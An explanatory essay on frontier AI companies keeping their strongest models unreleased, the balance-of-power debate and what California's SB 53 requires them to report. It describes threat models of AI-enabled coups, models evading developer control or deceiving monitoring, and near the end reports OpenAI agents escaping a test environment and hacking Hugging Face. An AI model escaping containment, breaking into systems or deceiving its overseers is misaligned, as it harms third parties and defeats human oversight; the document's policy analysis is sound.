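# Mandatory disclosure about unreleased AI models and the balance of power

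## Unreleased models and the balance-of-power argument

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train it by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. The companies that build the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rarely release a new model on the day training ends. They first test it, use it internally, and sometimes give a few customers early access. During those weeks or months, the public, rival companies and most of government may not know how strong the model is, or even that it exists.

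California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report some information about unreleased models, and several US proposals would go further. Part of the case for these requirements is about safety (accidents, theft, misuse), and part is about the balance of power. Some people think the world stays reasonably safe as long as many parties have AI systems of about the same strength, because each party then keeps the others in check. Whether their systems are about equally strong today depends partly on models that outsiders cannot see.

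### From training to release

Training starts with pretraining, when the model learns patterns from a very large body of text and code. The developer then trains it further with other methods, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for passing tests. Staff can start using the model at almost any point in this process. The developer may then give selected organisations access under conditions, as with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Public release, if it happens, comes last.

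*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as "making an AI system available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing ...". The word "exclusively" means that the definition leaves out a model that partner firms also use, even if the public cannot access it.

Internal deployment can last a long time. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before customers did, and the company finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues collected these cases from company statements and the press, and they acknowledge that the evidence is thin because developers publish little about what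 they run internally. The internal version of a model may also differ from the one released to customers. For instance, developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

The report gives two main reasons a company might keep its best model to itself. The first is research speed. AI researchers are the scarcest labour in an AI company, and a model that can do their work could turn hundreds of them into the equivalent of tens of millions. Selling access to that model might then bring in less than using it to build the next one. The second is secrecy. Rivals can buy access to a released model and learn from it, so a company that expects the winner to take most of the market has reason to wait until its model is clearly the best.

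By late 2026, safety concerns had become another prominent motive for withholding models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and neither company announced such a policy. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

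### The model behind the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has been unusually public about one unreleased model. On 8 September 2026 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, which carries a million-dollar prize. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) credits the proof to an internal system. According to *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator ClawBeat, OpenAI called the model behind that system "significantly more capable" than its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. So OpenAI's staff already had a better model in the same month that customers first got the flagship.

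Four weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger, wide-ranging batch of new results from the same internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI service. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date.

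Outsiders could only partly infer how strong the model is. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the rest needed human readers. Within two days, experts had found a serious error that led to the withdrawal of three papers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed. That seems the right complaint, because successes alone establish a model's minimum ability but not its limits.

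The model was still not public at the end of November. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) distinguishes from the unreleased systems that worried the employees.

The gap between the best model that people can use and the best model that exists is different from how much outsiders know about that gap. In what follows, "hidden frontier" means only what people outside a company do not know about the capability of its strongest unreleased models. When OpenAI published its manuscripts, the hidden frontier shrank, although nobody outside the company gained access to the model.

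Even inside a company, knowledge of what unreleased models can do can be incomplete. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison reproduces a 2025 post by an AI researcher about a mathematics result. The researcher wrote that staff at a leading laboratory "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else", but that this result had surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers.

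### The argument for a balance, and the objection

According to the balance-of-power argument, if many parties had AI systems of similar strength, none could count on using theirs to dominate the others. If one tried, for example through cyberattacks or by cornering a market, the others could use comparable systems to defend themselves. Nobody would then have to trust any single company or government to be benevolent.

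Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, emphasized what would happen without such a spread. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that he saw the concentration of power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else". He blamed people who want to restrict access to AI for safety reasons. In remarks reported by The Decoder, he warned that a handful of American and Chinese companies would take control of AI platforms if governments regulated open-source AI. His remedy is open models, which anyone can download and run.

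Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for "defensive acceleration", which means deliberately favouring technologies that protect over those that attack. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that if every AI grows exponentially, "whatever the existing different ratios of power are all get preserved". If growth is faster than exponential, he argues, a small lead widens. His worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic discovery, that one party uses to reach all the other improvements before anyone else.

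If two developers grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their strengths stays constant. But if stronger models did faster research, the growth rate would rise with strength, and the leader would pull further ahead. In the simplest toy model of this effect, each developer grows at a speed proportional to the square of its own strength. A leader that starts 10 per cent ahead is then about 22 per cent ahead when the follower has doubled its strength, 83 per cent ahead when the follower has reached five times its starting strength, and eleven times as strong as the follower when the follower has reached ten times. Real progress need not follow this rule, but this effect is why a modest and temporary lead worries people who expect AI to automate AI research.

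The objection is that the ratios may already be wrong, because they compare only the models on the market. If one company has held back a much stronger model, that comparison does not show who could dominate whom. The company could also benefit from the model without selling it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, argues that developing a highly capable model might by itself give a laboratory immense power, and that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use it.

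The best-known form of the objection is *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, a leading company keeps its strongest models for its own use. Buterin replied that July, and Kokotajlo (2025) posted a copy of the reply with his own comments as *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027*. Buterin summarizes the scenario as superhuman AI by 2027 and, by 2030, either utopia (from an American point of view) or the annihilation of humanity. The scenario is evidence of little beyond what its writers think likely. Stix and colleagues describe the same mechanism in general terms: a company applies its models to AI research, progress speeds up out of sight, and power builds up that nobody outside can detect or constrain.

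*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, offers some evidence on growth so far. According to the summary in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's pretraining progress accelerated steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and computing investment, and only partly to automation. Pachocki also thinks that an avalanche of fundamental advances could come "as soon as 2027", because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. That is uncomfortably close to Buterin's worst case, but it is a forecast by one company about itself.

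### Four conditions for a balance

Besides multiple players, a balance of power requires four conditions: knowledge of the leader's strength, comparable strength, means to act, and time to act. This breakdown is this reference's own.

Pachocki's essay is a good example of disclosing knowledge. He published OpenAI's internal measurements of log-perplexity, which is the average, over a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the model under the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the run of mathematical breakthroughs began after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki concedes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But the scores come from OpenAI's own evaluation set, so nobody can compare them with another company's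 without a shared test. Pachocki also expects new capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which, so even if a developer disclosed everything it knew, some frontier capabilities could remain unknown. He had no duty to publish the figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kokotajlo thanking him with the words "More than Anthropic did!"

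The autumn of 2026 brought some reassuring evidence that two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were of comparable strength. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's. The same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with an unreleased research version of Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof's 17 million lines of Lean through several checking programs and found every step valid. If OpenAI had a large hidden lead in mathematics in September, it no longer looked large by November. But mathematics is only one field, human experts worked on the Anthropic proofs, and two American companies of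 similar strength are not the wide spread of power that LeCun has in mind.

A party can be fully informed and still have no means to act. After Mills's report appeared, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called on his fellow Democrats to prioritise oversight of AI laboratories and said the public deserved to hear from the worried employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Such a call does not itself give anyone the means to inspect a model or halt a training run. The ability to act is also separate from strength, because a government with no frontier model of its own may have legal powers that no rival company has.

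The Navier–Stokes affair is a strong example of how little time a rival can have. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year and had their breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that someone had resolved two of the prize problems, set its agents to work, and had its own proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) sets out this sequence from both sides' statements. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts that he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool, and OpenAI denied having used their data or ideas. Whether or not it had, Buckmaster and Alpöge had less than a week once OpenAI began, despite their long head start, and they responded by hastily publishing their own version.

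### Telling and giving

Telling people about a model is different from letting them use it, and the two serve different conditions. Information alone can protect people. METR gives the example of image generation, where people who know that models can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene can distrust such pictures without having a model themselves. A government can also learn from the information that it has something to regulate. But the information doesn't make anyone stronger, except to the extent that rivals learn from it how to catch up.

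Physicists were arguing over this in 2026. In the blog post *Getting Access*, the mathematician Peter Woit relays hearsay about an invitation-only workshop. He had heard that a small group of American theorists was arranging preferred access to models and computing power from the leading laboratories, and that some participants would not discuss ideas in front of people connected to those laboratories because they feared others would exploit those ideas with better models. The fear is still understandable, and even full information about those models would not remove it.

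Some people whom Mills describes take a position in between. They would keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit from the models' work through products for science, mathematics and business. LeCun's open models are at the opposite end, since anyone who downloads one can use it without the developer's permission. Open release is not an option for the models in question, because many of the employees who work with them do not believe that even an ordinary commercial release would be safe.

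## Three views of what disclosure can do

Companies will probably keep some of their strongest models to themselves for at least a while, and people disagree about how much requiring reports on those models would help. Some expect reports to repair most of the damage to the balance of power, because they think a small group can gain overwhelming power only if nobody notices in time to object. Others want the reports but think the leading company would stay as far ahead as before. Still others think reports would do more harm than good by speeding up rivals, helping thieves or wasting money.

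### Secrecy as the source of the danger

Kokotajlo argued strongly for disclosure in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance that someone would train one by the end of the decade and that it would stay secret for some months. He guessed that the public typically learned of a new capability three to nine months after it existed, and he expected the gap to grow. He thought a company's leaders would keep AGI secret because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. He cited the precedent of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid their work on the first atomic bomb from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

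Secrecy would leave a very small group to make decisions that affect everyone. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to judge whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to read their findings. They would have to decide which uses of the AI to allow, whether to track who uses it for what, and whose side it should take if the company and the government came into conflict. He thinks the most likely result is an AI whose goals differ from what this group believes them to be. But even a perfectly obedient AI would give the group unprecedented power. Even if its members had no bad intentions at the start, they might fear that they would stand trial for earlier reckless decisions if they handed power back, and so ask the AI how to avoid that.

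Stix and colleagues point out that large hardware purchases have so far been a useful sign that a company is making progress. That sign could disappear if AI systems sped up research mainly by improving software, so outsiders might not notice the progress. They illustrate the speed with a short calculation. One published estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. If AI systems raised this to nine times a year, efficiency after *t* years would be 9^*t* times its starting value. It would reach 3 when *t* is one half, so the company would make a year's progress at the old rate in six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, although measured by time it is a doubling.

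The same formula can be used to estimate the size of a secret lead. If a company worked at the faster pace for Kokotajlo's three to nine months, its algorithms would end up about 1.3 to 2.3 times as efficient as those of a rival that started level and kept to the ordinary pace. That lead would be useful but hardly overwhelming. The more alarming scenarios require each new model to speed up work on the next. Stix and colleagues think this could happen, but they leave it out of their calculation.

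They also doubt that the usual restraints on a company would work once it had pulled ahead. Regulators may be too slow to investigate a company that makes decisions at machine speed. Workers have little bargaining power when AI systems do most of the work, and developers could train those systems not to strike. The company might acquire abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without elections or a constitution to limit their use. All of this could happen without a plot, since a government could unintentionally give away much of its power by coming to depend on one company's AI for critical operations.

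If secrecy makes this possible, people should learn about the models early, while they can still object. *Only the US can make us ready for AGI, but Europe just made us readier* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, applies this reasoning to officials. The group argues that a government that watches capabilities rise "in real time" can hire experts and learn how to oversee the companies, but probably can't respond well if it hears nothing until the President gets "a midnight phone call". The group also wants companies to make their safety plans now. Nobody yet knows which rules will favour them, so they will probably accept fairer rules today than they would once they have AGI.

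CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology policy. The US government understood many earlier technologies because it helped fund and develop them, but private companies hold most of the critical information about frontier AI. CSET calls transparency "a prerequisite" for an appropriate response by government and civil society. Its list of what the public should know includes who has access to capabilities, such as hacking and military strategy, that could help individuals consolidate power. CSET also wants legal protection for employees who speak out. Current and former staff of AI companies have complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worry them don't yet involve breaking any law.

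Kokotajlo wants the public and outside scientists to know too. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to studying the models and the companies' safety arguments. He concedes that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions, but says they would hear from a wider range of people first. He also thinks a takeover by a small group would be less likely because the rest of society would know more about what was happening.

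Kokotajlo says little about how knowledge would turn into resistance, though that last step is crucial for the balance of power. His account of the White House shows that a lot depends on who is told. He predicts that even a power-hungry company would tell the President. If the company kept quiet, a whistleblower might alarm the President into shutting the project down. But if it had told him and framed the matter as keeping dangerous technology out of Chinese hands, he would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. On this account, confidential disclosure to one powerful office could protect the people it is supposed to restrain.

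One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* goes further, arguing that an honest report to the President would merely transfer the overwhelming power to him. The commenter also doubts that going public would help, since no existing voting system can turn the wishes of all humanity into instructions for an AI. That standard is very high, and ordinary democracies don't meet it for any decision. But the point about the President is good, because the case for disclosure as a way to restore the balance of power is much stronger when the information reaches legislators, courts, the public and the company's own staff than when it reaches only one official.

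### A lead that everyone knows about

Another comment on the same post responds to Kokotajlo's observation that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The commenter's explanation is that some scientists and engineers didn't want any one country to be able to dictate to all the others. Telling Congress could not have prevented that, because Congress would only have gained knowledge of the bomb. Spying for the Soviet Union could, because it helped a rival power build its own.

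Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known argument for sharing more than information in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or expose the plot. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, hackers and planners, a few people who control those systems might be able to seize power without anyone else's consent. Stix and colleagues draw on this argument and list several ways it could happen. Plotters might exploit AI systems that obey illegal orders because the developer specified their behaviour badly or someone gave them a hidden loyalty. They might also hack into automated military systems and take them over, develop weapons in secret, gradually turn an industrial advantage into a military one, or paralyse a country's defences before anyone could organise resistance.

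Information helps with some of these more than others. If outsiders could study how a company specifies its models' behaviour, they might notice that the models would follow illegal orders. Secret weapons development becomes harder if the company has to describe what its models are doing. But if a legislature learns that a company's unreleased model can break into military networks, somebody still has to find and fix the weaknesses before the model exploits them, and that may take a model of about the same strength. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore ask for shared capabilities as well as information, in line with the balance-of-power argument.

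The gap may mostly close on its own. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post written after the arrival of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking-capable model, argues that AI capabilities have always spread quickly, so competitors and eventually open models will probably match Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic were close in mathematics in late 2026, which fits that history. However, the post expects others to catch up "once Mythos-level capabilities are released", so its argument is less reassuring about a model that stays inside the company.

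Diffusion doesn't guarantee safety either. The same post warns that as such capabilities spread, fewer people will be needed to attack important digital infrastructure. A small group wouldn't have to overpower everyone else if it could cause disruption at the right moment. This is a problem for the balance-of-power argument, because equally strong parties can deter one another only if attacking isn't much easier than defending. Sharing capabilities would therefore require some control over who gets them and for what purpose.

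### When information changes behaviour

Other industries have had disclosure laws for decades, with mixed results. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen American and international policies and found that such policies often fail or even backfire because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) uses the term "targeted transparency" for such policies, which compel disclosure to achieve a specific objective when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Calorie counts on American menus, for example, are meant to lead diners to choose lighter meals and restaurants to offer them.

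The most useful part of Fung, Weil and colleagues' work for AI is the "action cycle", their account in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004) of what has to happen for a report to produce a result. The law makes an organisation produce new information. The people who receive the information notice it, think about it and act on it. The organisation then notices their response, thinks about it and changes what it does. The change also has to be one that the policymakers wanted. Fung and colleagues conclude that disclosure generally works only when both sides make the information part of their everyday decisions, a condition they call "double-sided embeddedness".

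Restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County is their example of success. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat and can easily walk to another restaurant. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses.

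Their example of failed disclosure is medical errors. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times as safe as others. Several states required hospitals to disclose errors, but it did little good. It often takes an expert investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable complication. Few people are present when an error happens, so honest reporting is very hard to enforce. Most patients don't use the disclosed information, because they rely on their doctors and families, or because an emergency or their insurance decides where they go.

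A report on an unreleased model resembles the hospital case more than the restaurant case. Deciding how dangerous a model is takes expertise, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Unlike diners or patients, customers also can't refuse to buy the model, because it isn't for sale. They might boycott the company's other products, and investors or staff might leave. But the AI Futures Project expects companies near AGI to care less and less about selling to the public, because using the models for their own research will be worth more. If that's right, the company would face less of the pressure that made restaurants clean their kitchens.

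The comparison is limited because Fung and colleagues study information that the law makes public, whereas some reports on AI models go to officials in confidence. They note that agencies have long collected information for experts to use in setting and enforcing standards, and that much of it ended up scattered in government files. An official with a clear rule to enforce doesn't need consumers to respond to the information. Stix and colleagues give an example from the chemical industry, where a manufacturer must show the US Environmental Protection Agency that a new substance won't pose an unreasonable risk before trying it on a test market. The agency uses this information to decide whether to allow the trial. If it does, the manufacturer must stay within limits on the quantity of the substance and the number of people exposed to it.

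Reporting can also change a company before anyone reads the report. The AI Futures Project expects the EU's code of practice to push companies to map out risks, appoint people to manage them, and document their security. Much of that work would remain even if the EU later lost its leverage, and the documents would be ready if the US government asked for them in an emergency. This helps safety more than it helps the balance of power, since a company that understands its models better might be both safer and further ahead.

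Even when companies respond to disclosure rules, they may do so in the wrong way. Fung and colleagues found that American manufacturers reduced their overall releases of harmful chemicals after a law required them to disclose those releases. But some may have switched to chemicals the law didn't cover, which were perhaps more toxic, and others just changed how they estimated their releases. An AI developer could similarly move its riskiest work to uses or kinds of models that the reporting rules don't cover.

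### Harm from disclosure

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI aggressively to seize power. He believed the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first. He changed his mind, partly because he now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. But his old position is still coherent for anyone who trusts the leading developer more than its competitors.

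Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a message reproduced by Willison (2024) that as AI came closer it would be "totally OK to not share the science". He reasoned that if AI capability leapt suddenly and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever was writing about research and code, so his argument applies to reports on unreleased models only to the extent that they reveal how the models work.

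A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* gives three reasons why Kokotajlo's proposals might help rivals. Other developers can learn from news of a result which line of research is worth pursuing. The news also helps them raise very large investments. And if outsiders can use the model, as Kokotajlo wants many researchers to do, rivals may be able to train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The first two reasons apply even if developers only have to report their results, without technical details.

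The Navier–Stokes affair is good evidence for the first, since rumours alone led OpenAI to set its agents to work. A rival that knows, or even suspects, that a problem has a solution can better decide where to use its computing power. But the incident also supports Kokotajlo's reply that secrets get out anyway, since OpenAI heard about the breakthrough even though no law required anyone to tell it.

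Kokotajlo's reply is mainly about China. He thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever they hear, and that the Chinese government will learn what American companies are doing through spying and hacking. Secrecy would therefore keep the American public uninformed while doing little to slow China, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He adds that a company's arguments that its model is safe don't help anyone build a stronger one.

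This is less convincing for rivals inside the United States. The commenter who raised the problem doubts that American companies spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so a report might tell them something new. Another commenter answers that a closer race is harmful only if a company with a bigger lead would spend more on safety. That is a fair point, but neither has data on it. Someone also suggested that the companies that guard their secrets best may be the ones that take safety most seriously, so forced disclosure might favor reckless companies over careful ones, though they didn't consider this a very strong objection.

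Theft is a separate risk. CSET supports disclosure but warns that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the most advanced American models and quickly adapt them, and that it might take years to make even some models safe from state hackers. Thieves would know what to look for if a public report showed that a company had a much stronger model than anything on sale. CSET therefore suggests that a government body handle the most sensitive details and pass them to agencies that can use them. For instance, it could notify the Department of Homeland Security that an AI system had become much better at hacking before the public heard of it.

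CSET says the US government might want to keep others uncertain about what American AI can do, at least while policymakers prepare a response. This secrecy could protect a national lead, but it could also cause other countries to misjudge American intentions, and CSET thinks too much of it would create mistrust abroad. CSET also expects companies to resist disclosure, because they want to hide their capabilities from competitors and avoid embarrassment over accidents.

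But industry has not opposed every such duty. The AI Futures Project reported in 2025 that all the leading American developers except Meta had said they intended to follow the EU's code. This is only weak evidence that they found its requirements harmless, because a company that refused could expect much closer scrutiny from European regulators.

The last objection is that disclosure can be wasteful. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the closing chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes organisations spending millions of dollars on information that is useless, out of date or unintelligible. The money is a minor issue for the few companies rich enough to build frontier models, but the loss of trust could matter more. City residents who get used to ignoring government alerts may miss an accurate warning of a terrorist attack. Officials who had read years of uneventful reports on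 AI models might likewise skim the one that described a dangerous lead.

Opponents of disclosure can also draw a better argument from Fung's action cycle than any of these on its own. A report does harm if even one rival or thief reads and uses it, but it helps only if an official reads it, understands it, has the power to act, and acts soon enough to change what the company does. If at least one of those steps usually fails, a disclosure law could do little harm and still not be worth having.

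### Four questions of fact

Much of this disagreement depends on questions that people can investigate, such as what the reports reveal. To support a balance of power, they would have to show how strong a company's best model is and what the company uses it for, which rivals would also like to know. A report that only describes safety procedures would do little to support the balance or to speed up a race. Even a candid report has limits. Stix and colleagues point out that researchers can only report what they can measure, and that rapid progress may make their tests obsolete before they have better ones.

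Whether anyone can check the reports matters just as much. Hospitals had reasons to hide their errors and few witnesses to contradict them. An AI company with a secret lead would be in much the same position. A false report might be worse than none if it led governments and rivals to think they were keeping up.

Disclosure may also help competitors. Kokotajlo suspects that company leaders and officials exaggerate how much openness would help America's adversaries, and they have an interest in doing so. But how much a report speeds up a competitor probably differs between a Chinese laboratory that already has spies and an American one that doesn't. It probably also depends on whether the report gives only a test score or describes how the company achieved it.

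Finally, the people who receive a report may not be able to respond in time. Stix and colleagues calculate that a company's algorithms become about 1.3 times as efficient in three months at the ordinary pace, and about 1.7 times at the faster one. A report that took three months to arrive would already be out of date by that much. To respond in time, the reader would already need to have either the legal authority to stop the company from using the model or a system strong enough to defend against it.

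## What California and New York require to be reported

California and New York both require the largest developers to tell a state office about certain dangers of using their own models internally. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a company to disclose that a particular unreleased model exists, though some of the required reports may reveal it.

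### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind it. AI changes so fast that regulating early might entrench the wrong policies, but waiting might leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

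The law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. But the main duties concerning unreleased models apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

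Revenue is an odd test for identifying companies with advanced unreleased models. A company that raised billions from investors but released no models and sold almost nothing would not have to report on its internal use of them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the law directs it to ensure that the revenue-based definition covers "well-resourced" developers. That would be a good reason to count investment as well as sales.

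Many of the duties depend on whether a developer has "deployed" a model. SB 53 defines this as making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so one outside customer is enough. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A preview for selected companies would therefore be deployment if they used the model for their own work, but probably not if they were mainly testing it. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model seems not to have been deployed, since outsiders received only its manuscripts.

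### What the public can read

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Section 22757.12(a)(4) requires the framework to cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires it to cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering.

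A reader of the framework can learn how a company decides that a capability is dangerous and what it would do if a model had that capability, but not whether an unreleased model already has it. The company must comply with its framework, so a promise to test every model before staff use it, for instance, would become legally binding. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

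The transparency report contains more about a specific model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. But the report isn't due until the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so if staff use a model for a year before any customer does, the public could wait that whole year for the report. The developer may also make any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify them where it can.

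SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban also covers unreleased models. A company may stay silent about an unreleased model, but it can't knowingly mislead the public about a catastrophic risk its own tests found.

### The confidential summary

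The internal-use summary is the only regular report specifically about models that a company uses itself. Section 22757.12(d) requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and sends to the office in writing. The law doesn't require the office to agree to that schedule.

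The word "any" leaves some doubt about whether a company must file when it hasn't made a new assessment. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* interprets the law as requiring a filing every quarter even if nothing has changed, and warns that the filings could become a formality. One could also argue that without an assessment there is nothing to summarise. The framework narrows this loophole, since a company has to describe in it how it assesses internal risks and then follow that description. But the law doesn't set a minimum number or quality of assessments.

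For anyone worried about power, the definition of catastrophic risk is a more serious limit. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
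- evade the control of its developer or user.

Doubling the speed of a company's research would not by itself make a model meet this definition. A model that hacked a government's computers under an executive's close supervision seems not to meet it either, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The law is mainly about weapons and models that nobody controls, whereas the AI-enabled coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe mostly depend on models that obey a few people.

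A careful summary would probably still reveal something about capabilities, because a company can hardly assess the risk of an autonomous cyberattack without finding out how well its model can hack. But the law does not require companies to report test scores, a list of models or a description of the work those models do.

Cal OES must also restrict the summary to staff with "a specific need to know", and the summary is exempt from California's public records law. According to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly, amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. The final law lets Cal OES and the attorney general forward reports of incidents and reports from employees to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use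 summaries. Officials might find another legal basis for sharing the summaries, but SB 53 doesn't require them to show any to legislators.

### Incidents and employees

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use.

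Few incidents must be reported under SB 53. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also qualifies. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

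In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law, called this a mistake. This could happen because, under the law's definition, a break-in that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage can count only if it involves the kind of deception the law specifies. Another amendment, listed in the California State Assembly analysis, limited certain categories to incidents that result in harm.

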